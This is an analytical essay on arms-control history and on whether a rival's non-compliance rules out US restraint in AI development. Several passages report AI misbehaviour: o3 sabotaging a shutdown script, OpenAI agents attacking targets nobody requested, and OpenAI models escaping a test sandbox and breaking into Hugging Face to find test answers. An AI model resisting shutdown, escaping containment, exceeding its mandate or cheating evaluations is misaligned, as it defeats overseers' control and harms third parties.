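In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, warning that they could start epidemics nobody could control. The United States would destroy its stocks and do only defensive research, whatever the Soviet Union did, so the State Department's Office of the Historian calls the decision unilateral. Under the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which set out the policies for both biological and chemical weapons, the United States still kept chemical weapons to deter other countries and to retaliate if deterrence failed. Nixon (1969) also assured Americans that an enemy who ignored these restraints could not surprise them, because the intelligence agencies would keep watching.

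Intelligence agencies missed much of the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union became a party to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, but the treaty has no inspections, and Soviet scientists went on developing biological weapons on a large scale. Many of them worked at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of laboratories and factories. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat. The United States formally charged the Soviet Union with non-compliance in January 1984, but the scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

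The United States did not resume making biological weapons. With Britain, it pressed Moscow to allow visits to suspect sites. The visits ended in the mid-1990s, and Washington later turned to sanctions. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) concludes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and still maintains it. Russia denies this, and the public evidence is mostly indirect, such as renovation work at closed military institutes that Moscow has never declared. The department also accuses North Korea of having a biological weapons programme. It stops short of accusing Iran of having one, because it finds some permitted medical research hard to tell from prohibited work.

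Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, wrote in his memoirs that when Nixon renounced biological weapons, he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were lying. A renunciation that nobody can check may reassure the public at home but not the rival.

Russia hid its breach of the INF Treaty inside tests that the treaty allowed. The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but it let either side test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia first flew the new 9M729 missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each flight could pass as legal, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile land-based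 missile with a prohibited range.

The United States noticed worrying activity by 2008, raised it with Moscow in 2013 and declared a violation in July 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggested that the delay may have occurred either because analysts disagreed about the missile or because no test had exceeded 500 kilometres until 2012 or 2013. The first explanation fits Coats' later account better, since he says that the long flights came first. Proving that Russia meant to base the missile on land was probably the harder problem. The treaty's on-site inspections could not help because they had ended on schedule in 2001.

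The United States then spent five years trying to bring Russia back into compliance. It called two meetings of the treaty's compliance commission, announced economic measures against the missile's makers, and began research on a missile of its own, which the treaty permitted. Russia did not acknowledge the 9M729 until the United States published its name in late 2017, and then said the missile could not fly 500 kilometres. In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to display it if the United States could check missile-defence launchers in Romania in return. The United States insisted that Russia destroy the missile, and left the treaty that August. President Trump had also complained that China, which was never a party, could build such missiles freely, so Russian cheating was probably not the only reason the United States left.

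Russia offered a moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, but NATO rejected it because Russia had already deployed one, the 9M729. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that Moscow dropped the offer in August 2025, citing American launchers sent to exercises in the Philippines and Australia. Two months later, Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) quoted a Ukrainian official who said Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August. One reportedly flew 1,200 kilometres, which would settle the dispute over the missile's range.

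The Americans had about eight years between the first signs and the first deployment, in December 2016, so they had time for a long dispute. Leads in AI have lasted months, so if two governments argued for as long over a suspicious training run, the model would be obsolete well before they finished.

### New START's suspension and expiry

Verification under New START stopped before the treaty's limits ended. The treaty allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he said Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine, but that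 he promised to respect the limits.

The United States matched the parts of Russia's breach that it could match safely. It withheld its own data and notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. But it stayed within the treaty's limits and offered to reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance. It also kept notifying Russia of missile launches in advance, under a separate 1988 agreement.

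Without inspections, the United States could no longer be sure whether Russia was committing small violations. The U.S. Department of State's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence that Russia did not go far over the limits in 2024, but says Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. A missile can carry several warheads, and satellites alone cannot show how many. Under the treaty, inspectors had been able to choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, up to ten times a year. The department called the uncertainty a serious concern, though it did not judge Russia's non-compliance a threat to national security.

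New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, and Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then said that Russia would observe the limits only as long as the United States did. This is conditional restraint, but Russia can no longer inspect American missiles to check whether the condition holds. RFE/RL reported that an American official, asked at an event in Washington whether the two sides were quietly keeping the limits, said he knew of no such agreement. The United States wants the next treaty to include China, which says that the United States and Russia must shrink their larger arsenals first. When the three presidents met in Shenzhen in November, they promised dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms-control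 talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

### Chemical attacks in Syria and theft online

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors, and the treaty's inspectorate, the OPCW, supervised their removal and destruction. But Syria had not declared everything. Reports of chlorine attacks began in 2014, and in April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

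The victims made the breach obvious, but investigators still had to establish who was responsible. The United States did not wait for their findings and fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the 2017 sarin attack. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government that October, and a month later Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal. The United States struck again in 2018, with Britain and France, after another suspected chemical attack. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The 2017 strikes evidently did not end the attacks, but no member left the treaty, and the United States finished destroying its own declared stockpile in July 2023.

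Inspectors in Syria confirmed the destruction of what the government had declared, but did not establish whether it had declared everything. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the same weakness in early nuclear inspections, which concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite these inspections.

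An online theft leaves less evidence than a gas attack. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping said that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to benefit its own companies. The understanding did not cover spying for reasons of state, so anyone checking compliance had to work out both who was behind an intrusion and how they meant to use the information.

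Within a month the security firm CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to China had targeted American technology and pharmaceutical companies, beginning the day after the announcement. Its competitor FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions by 72 suspected Chinese groups had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. But the fall began in mid-2014, a year before the understanding. The United States had just indicted five Chinese officers at that time, and Xi was beginning to reorganise the armed forces. FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected, so part of the fall may reflect hackers getting better at hiding.

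By November 2018, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the understanding. A month later, American prosecutors charged two men they linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The United States had no restraint of its own to withdraw, because it had always denied stealing secrets for its companies. The case therefore offers evidence about measurement, but little about how a state behaves when it has given up something it wanted and its rival cheats.

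### Leaving the landmine treaty

Members of the 1997 landmine treaty may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Russia never joined, and it has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, and the last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. The five argued that a country preparing for a possible Russian invasion should not deny itself a weapon that Russia would use. None of them claimed that another member had cheated.

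The states that left the mine ban treaty had all known when they joined that Russia was outside it. Since then, war had become more likely, and they expected mines to be more useful. Norway also borders Russia but stayed, arguing that the treaty was worth more than the weapon. Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. It instead announced that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide for.

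### Conditions for success and the strength of verification

According to Lamberth and Scharre, whether a limit lasts depends on how much states want it and how well they can carry it out. States want limits on weapons that seem cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising and that bring little military advantage. To carry them out, they need a clear rule, armed forces able to obey it, a way to check on each other, and few enough countries whose participation is essential. Total bans have usually fared better in wartime than rules that permit some uses. Legal form matters little, because states mostly comply for fear that others will respond in kind. Britain, France and the Soviet Union made this explicit when they accepted the 1925 Geneva Protocol, declaring that a violation by others would release them from it.

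Lamberth and Scharre counted the landmine ban among the successes before the withdrawals. The rule was just as clear in 2025, but Russia, the country that mattered most to the five states that withdrew, was not bound by it. Lamberth and Scharre's conditions for successful arms control can account for this. Their weakness as a theory is that they have no fixed weights, so after almost any failure one can find a condition that was missing.

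In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues at Uppsala University in Sweden tried to measure one of these conditions by scoring the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines the number of verification methods, the depth of inspectors' access, the inspectors' independence, whether inspections are automatic, provisions for national technical means, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover.

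| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START I (New START's predecessor, 1991) | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | 48.8 |
| Open Skies (observation flights, 1992) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.8 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on verification on average, though there are many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, meaning that Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand inspections. They find that treaties with many parties have weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous.

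Agreements with high scores have not always lasted. New START and the INF Treaty score near the top, and both have ended. The Biological Weapons Convention scores near the bottom but is still in force, with 186 parties at the end of 2024. Its low score is consistent with the Soviet biological weapons programme going undetected for years.

The scores need careful interpretation. Wan and colleagues chose the weights, counting the number of methods and the depth of access most heavily, though readers can change the weights in an online tool. The work came out of a two-day event in April 2026. The scores appear to reflect what a treaty provides for, not what happens in a given year, so the INF Treaty keeps its high score although its inspections had stopped before Russia tested the missile. The Antarctic Treaty's score looks too low, since the treaty lets observers go anywhere in Antarctica at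 any time. The 31 agreements are only a selection from the underlying database, which covers agreements since 1817, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*.

Baker examines the results of agreements rather than their provisions, and covers only nuclear agreements. He finds that the strongest verification system of each type has had no known major failure and detected the few serious violations that states attempted. This finding is necessarily based on known violations, so it would exclude any that a state successfully hid. He also counts the detection of the Russian missile as a success, although it took years to detect.

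### Whether one cheater ends restraint

The large arms control treaties have survived cheating by a single member. The United States did not resume making biological weapons when it learned of the Soviet programme, and no state left the Chemical Weapons Convention over Syria's violations. North Korea was already violating the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it announced its withdrawal in 2003, and neither Japan nor South Korea has built a nuclear weapon since, although both have American protection. After Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon, governments strengthened nuclear inspections.

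Two-party treaties have been more fragile. Russian cheating helped end the INF Treaty, and after Russia stopped sending New START data, the United States stopped sending its own. Even so, the United States stayed in the INF Treaty for five years after accusing Russia of violating it, and kept to New START's limits for three years after Russia suspended its participation.

A likely reason for the difference is that a government in a two-party treaty holds back only to influence one rival. If that rival cheats, the government has little reason to stay. Leaving a treaty with more than 180 parties, however, may encourage many others to leave too. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have only two parties, like the INF Treaty. But the two-party treaties also covered nuclear forces, on which the great powers most depend, so a handful of cases cannot show whether the number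 of parties or the type of weapon explains the difference.

The choice of cases also biases the evidence. A list of broken treaties leaves out agreements that governments rejected for fear of cheating, such as the complete nuclear test ban that the superpowers gave up in 1963 after failing to agree on inspections. Leaving these out makes the threat of cheating look less damaging than it is. But a treaty's collapse attracts far more attention than a small breach that diplomats settle quietly, which makes actual cheating look more damaging than it is. States also cannot respond to breaches they have not discovered. American restraint in the 1970s is weak evidence that Washington would tolerate Soviet cheating, because American officials did not yet know how much there was.

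### Whether restraint survives when a weapon has little military value

Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons but keep chemical ones for retaliation is the best evidence that a weapon's military value affects whether states give it up. The same government made both choices on the same day, facing the same rival, so differences between countries or periods cannot explain why it treated the two weapons differently. The low value of biological weapons to a nuclear power also helps to explain why the discovery of Soviet cheating changed American policy so little.

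Governments can value the same weapon very differently. Soviet leaders thought biological weapons worth a huge secret effort. Syria's government was fighting for survival and found uses for chemical weapons that stronger armies had abandoned. A rival may similarly want AI that designs pathogens even if the US government sees no use for it. Nixon's example gives no reason to expect restraint over AI for cyberattack, because intelligence agencies already value it.

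The INF Treaty is evidence against the claim that arms control works best for weapons of low military value. Early in 2017 James Mattis, the incoming defence secretary, wrote that Russia's violation would bring it no significant military advantage, but he feared that tolerating it could erode other agreements. By October 2018 he was calling the situation untenable, and the United States soon left the treaty. New START also fits the claim poorly, because both countries accepted limits on their most valuable weapons. They could do so because 1,550 warheads each were still enough to deter an attack. Low military value may matter more for banning a weapon than for limiting its numbers.

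Analysts also tend to judge a weapon's value after they know whether armies gave it up. If armies gave it up easily, it looks useless, and the theory seems to be right. A fair test needs estimates made before anyone knew the outcome. Mattis made one of the few such estimates in these cases, and it counts against the theory. Lamberth and Scharre also list the ban on blinding lasers as a success, but states banned these lasers before armies relied on them, and nobody knows how many armies would have wanted them.

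## The argument that a rival's non-compliance rules out restraint

States have sometimes kept to their own limits after a rival cheated. Many American opponents of an AI slowdown think it would be a serious mistake to take that chance with China. Their argument has five premises, though few people state them all:

1. China will not comply, whether it refuses to take part or signs and cheats.
2. The United States would not see the cheating, or would see it too late.
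3. A lead in AI gives its holder large or lasting power.
4. Holding back gives up that lead.
5. A country can answer a rival's offensive AI capability only with the same capability.

They conclude that the United States should not hold back.

Politicians mostly rely on the first and third premises. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). In early September 2026 he also warned that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). A few days later President Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins". ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) notes that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics.

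The fullest version of the argument, with all five premises, is in Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part on the current state of AI, which includes the case against verification. This is unusual, but it is no reason to think the case is wrong.

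In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted much of the argument. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful systems was too simple to suppress, and that if companies in democracies held back, authoritarian countries would continue. He saw no way to persuade or compel them to stop. By September he had changed his mind about slowing down, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called for deliberate pacing. But he still considers a Chinese lead dangerous, and says democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. The same beliefs about China can therefore support either a limited slowdown or none.

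### Whether China would hold back

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an agreement and then break it. They argue that China has long taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. They think American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it. They also cite a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an operation against about thirty targets, and broke into roughly four of them. Less than four months before the disclosure, China's premier had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

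The campaign is good evidence that Chinese agencies will use AI for attack when no agreement forbids it, but weaker evidence of what they would do under an agreement. The trade record is more relevant, but a government that bends trade rules to help its companies gain market share may judge the risks of a military agreement differently.

Prominent Chinese experts have rejected a general slowdown. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount," according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But he favoured restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace and called for compulsory reporting of accidents. Xataka's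 *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador* summarises the Chinese position as accepting controls but rejecting a pause.

The Chinese government has been less definite. When a journalist asked about Amodei's September essay, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering" and confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Guo was responding to how Amodei had framed the issue, not taking a position on any particular way of pacing. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reported that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had just called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

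At the White House on 24 September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Trump said in Shenzhen two months later that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) A Chinese official could therefore use the first premise against the United States, citing Trump's words as evidence.

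China's domestic rules show that the government will impose some burdens on its own companies. Zhao distinguishes the binding rules from the guidance. The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services are binding and apply to companies that offer AI to the public in mainland China. These companies may have to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch, and regulators can inspect their training data and algorithms. AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a national standards committee, addresses the American worries more directly. It lists the risks of models improving themselves, deceiving their evaluators or breaking out of test environments, and asks developers to check safety during training. But it is only guidance, and gives no independent evaluator a legal right to watch a training run. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, although the government said in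 May that it was speeding up work on one.

These rules have little bearing on offensive AI. They apply to services offered to the public, so they would probably not cover a model that the armed forces trained for their own use. But they are evidence against the idea that Chinese leaders see no danger in the technology. A government that already worries about models escaping control has its own reason to want some limits.

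China also says that American calls for a slowdown are meant to preserve American dominance. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The newspaper is not neutral, but the essay gives some support to its charge. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible, and he combines pacing with limits on China's access to chips and American models. Zhao expects Beijing to assess the competitive effects of such a proposal along with its safety benefits. Victor Gao, of the Centre for China and Globalisation, says China will never allow any country to dominate AI.

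The evidence supports a narrower premise than the argument relies on. China has shown no interest in a slowdown that would keep it behind. The United States has not offered China equal limits, so nobody knows how China would respond to such an offer, or whether it would comply if it agreed.

Dodge and Hochberg's second reason why China wants arms control is that it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. This gives China a motive to sign and something to lose by cheating, since the United States would presumably speed up again if it caught China. How well that threat deters cheating depends on how likely China is to be caught.

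### Whether cheating would come to light in time

Dodge and Hochberg say it is "almost impossible" to verify an AI agreement with an adversary. The same model might do legal work, write scam emails and help design proteins in a single day, and an inspector would see no change in the building. This is a serious problem for any rule about a model's purpose, but less so for a cap on all large training runs.

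Dodge and Hochberg reject that kind of ceiling too. Yet they want the United States to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and they describe hardware as the most visible part of the system. The two positions are compatible, since a country can refuse to sell chips without entering a foreign data centre. But officials who can track chips well enough to deny them can at least begin to estimate how many a rival holds. Dodge and Hochberg reply that the present controls leak badly. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers containing restricted chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking such chips through cloud services. Prosecutors and journalists uncovered these cases, some from public tender documents, so they are evidence that people evade the controls and that some evasion is discovered. A military programme would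 presumably leave fewer public traces.

The paper's main historical example, German rearmament in violation of the Treaty of Versailles, was a failure of enforcement. The other parties knew about the rearmament and did not act, so better inspections would have made no difference. The Soviet biological weapons programme is better evidence for the second premise, because it went on for years before other governments understood its scale.

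How quickly a breach must be detected depends on what the violator could do before then. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports Amodei's view that an agreement with authoritarian governments needs either strong verification or limits so narrow that a breach would not bring an existential military advantage. Under such narrow limits, the United States could tolerate some delay in detection, so the argument's second premise depends on its third.

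### What a lead in AI confers

Amodei agrees with Bessent about the danger. He writes that if projects associated with the Communist Party took the lead and kept control of their systems, they could militarily dominate democracies, for instance with AI-driven drones. In June, in an essay that followed the release of Mythos Preview to selected partners, he called AI models tools of "national strategic consequence". In May, Anthropic had published two scenarios for 2028. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, one has American models 12 to 24 months ahead, and the other has China close to parity, in which case Anthropic expects safety standards to erode. The company argued that a government could field a new capability in targeting, swarm coordination or finding software flaws within weeks of acquiring it.

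The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes that timetable in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He has studied the spread of more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they took a long time to change economies and armies. Electricity transformed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics and much less through impressive new weapons. China may be especially slow to adopt AI, since its businesses use the cloud at half the American rate despite the country's strong cloud-computing companies. Ding also points to an OpenAI team of three engineers who built software entirely with AI-written code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the code. An army would have to make such adjustments on a much larger scale.

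Ding's evidence is persuasive for armies as a whole, but less so for cyberattack. The hackers who used Claude Code against thirty targets rented a commercial product, whereas electrification required wires, motors and new factories. Ding allows that AI that speeds up its own development might spread faster than earlier technologies, and he doubts that it will help attackers more than defenders. After his essay appeared in May, Amodei reported in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. This makes a lead more valuable to whoever can use it, but does not by itself retrain troops.

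Drones show the gap between having a good model and having military power. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that fielding them also requires finding the minerals, making the parts, building the factories, training the crews and moving the machines to the battlefield. One country could have the best model while the other has AI working in more factories and vehicles. This dependence on industry is a reason to doubt that whoever wins AI wins everything, but it does not remove the American fear of falling behind, because China has the larger industrial base. Amodei argued in January 2025 that if the two countries had equal models, China could devote more talent, money and attention to military uses. If he is right, an American lead in models might only offset an advantage China already has, and a Chinese lead would add to it. Ding rejects Amodei's premise because he finds that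 China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology and staff between its military and civilian sectors.

Bauschard judges an advantage by whether it changes what one side can do to the other. A system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure, and that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from, would meet that test, while a lead of a few points on a leaderboard would not. It also matters whether the advantage lasts beyond the rival's next release. Measured leads have so far lasted months, which is long enough to steal a great deal of information but probably too short to build a new kind of army.

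A lead can also provoke the rival. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. This is speculation about how a secretive government would behave, but it follows from the third premise, because the more power a lead confers, the more reason the follower has to prevent it.

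The third premise is therefore most convincing for cyberattack and for a system that could greatly speed up its own improvement. It is weaker for weapons that must be manufactured, at least over the few months that one side's lead has usually lasted.

### Whether holding back gives up the lead

*America and China*, Dan Wang's essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, puts the American lead over China in late 2026 at six to nine months. Amodei put it at six to twelve months at the end of November. It seems obvious that the United States would lose such a small lead if it slowed down and China didn't.

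How soon China would catch up if the United States slowed down depends on how much of China's speed comes from following American work. Suppose, using invented figures, that the American lead is eight months and American developers cut their pace by half. If Chinese developers keep their full pace, the gap shrinks by half a month every month, and they draw level after 16 months. If they slow by a quarter because they have less to copy, catching up takes 32 months. If they also slow by half, they never catch up. A complete American halt would have a very different effect from this modest slowdown, because Chinese developers working at full pace would then catch up in eight months.

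ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers. Chinese developers can learn from American models' outputs, published research and proven efficiency gains, and sometimes through theft. Limits on American compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step in capability requires a multiple of the previous compute, so giving up a large share of its chips sets a developer back less than one might expect.

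If American companies instead kept building at full speed but delayed releasing their models to allow more time for safety tests, China would have fewer new models to learn from. According to ChinaTalk, this could preserve the real gap or even widen it. But the delay would not slow development of the capability itself, and it would help little against a rival that steals unreleased models.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American advantage lies mainly in having about nine times as much AI compute as China. Wang puts the ratio at roughly seven, and 80,000 Hours' figure implied about sixteen. More chips let a country run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and use more AI in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. Parrack considers several ways the advantage could fail, including a collapse of export controls, or China pooling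 its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. On his figure, if three companies split the American compute equally, each would still have three times China's total. That calculation is generous, because much of the American compute belongs to other firms or serves customers.

These estimates suggest that the United States has room for some restraint, but they do not show how large a lead it should keep. Qian met people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before they would be comfortable with pacing. When she asked them how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is that more is always better. For anyone who holds that view, no measurement of the gap could justify slowing down, so the fourth premise is no longer a factual claim.

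### Whether attack needs an answer in kind

Dodge and Hochberg write that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one." Bessent made a similar claim in November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks.

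For software, a rival's non-compliance is a much stronger argument for possessing offensive AI capabilities than for using them. Defenders need much the same tools as attackers, so a country that gave up models able to write exploits would have trouble protecting itself. But it could keep them for defence and still refrain from breaking into foreign power grids or giving the tools to others.

Defenders can also remove the weaknesses that attackers would exploit. In December 2026, American security agencies issued a statement on recent advances in cryptography. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that the government and companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft urged a rapid change to codes designed to withstand quantum computers. Better codes would protect people's bank accounts, which a stockpile of code-breaking tools would not do. However, thezvi also gives Bessent some support, warning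 that AI may break things nobody expected and that the consequences could be terrifying if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. That lead gives defenders time, but it helps only if they use it.

Biological weapons are a clearer exception. A country cannot stop an epidemic by designing a pathogen of its own. It needs early detection, treatments and vaccines, and it may need AI to develop them. It can also deter an attack by threatening a different kind of retaliation, as the United States did after 1969, when it gave up biological weapons but kept nuclear ones.

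Such a threat works only if the victim can identify the attacker and is willing to carry out the threat. Neither is certain after a cyberattack carried out through a criminal gang, and a threat against a government does little to deter a terrorist group. Even clear retaliation can fail, as it did in Syria, where chemical attacks continued after American missile strikes in 2017. A matching arsenal would not have helped there either, since the United States still held chemical weapons awaiting destruction and they did not deter the attacks.

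Autonomous weapons are an intermediate case, in which a rival's non-compliance can rule out some restraints but not others. Bauschard, though critical of the race, accepts that better Chinese drones would require American drones and defences able to counter them. If an attack came too fast for people to direct the response, the defending machines would have to select their own targets, but they would not need the ability to attack cities.

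### Which forms of restraint the argument reaches

The conclusion can hold without all five premises. If China openly refuses to take part, the second premise is unnecessary because there is no hidden cheating to detect. If China signs, the argument needs the second premise as well as the first, because otherwise the United States could resume as soon as it noticed a breach. The argument also requires that restraint do some harm. The United States might lose a lead that matters, which requires both the third and fourth premises, or it might face an attack that only the same capability could answer, which requires the fifth.

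The argument also has an unstated premise, that falling behind is more dangerous than racing. Trump defends it by saying that the warnings concern things that won't happen and that winning would help to address the risks. The premise is harder for Dodge and Hochberg to defend, because they take the warnings seriously. They describe an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is "incredibly important", but they also recommend that the United States go as quickly as possible.

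Amodei's change of mind can be read as a change only in his view of the danger. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said that two evenly matched countries would both rationally keep going "absent very strong evidence of danger". By September he thought that evidence had arrived. He was especially worried by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. If a country's own system is dangerous enough, holding back can be worthwhile even while a rival races, as it was in the highest range of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model. How dangerous these systems are is still in dispute, and knowing whether China would keep its word would not settle that.

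The table applies the argument to six forms of restraint.

| Form of restraint | Premises that matter most | Strength of the argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Halting all frontier development, with no checks on China | 1, 3 and 4 | Strong, unless one's own systems are the greater danger |
| Slowing down by less than the lead | 3 and 4 | Weak while the lead can be measured and lasts |
| Accepting equal limits on training, with checks | 2 and 3 | Depends on how fast checks detect a breach |
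| Keeping a finished model from general release | 4 | Weak, since the developer still has the model |
| Giving up AI that designs pathogens | 5 | Weak if medical defences and other deterrents work |
| Requiring a person's approval for major military operations | 5 | Depends on whether the delay would decide a battle |

The Trump administration has already accepted the last of these, at least in words. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes an account from China's state news agency, Xinhua, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. Neither government put the understanding in writing. Following it would also mean giving up some speed, and Kitsch Liao of the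 Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI precisely so that they can decide faster than their opponents. A rival might gain the lead by breaking a general pause but would gain only some speed in battle by breaking this understanding, so Bessent could endorse the understanding and still oppose a pause.

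## Holding back without a rival's agreement

Some kinds of restraint may be worthwhile even if China races. People defend unilateral restraint on the grounds that a capability endangers whoever builds it, that a leader can safely give up some of its lead, or that some acts are wrong whatever others do. A rival's refusal to reciprocate weakens each argument to a different degree.

### Capabilities that endanger their owner

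In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of several of its models while testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. The company had switched off some of the safeguards that its public models carry and was relying on an isolated test environment (OpenAI, 2026). The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, escaped this environment and reached the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. They also got into accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems.

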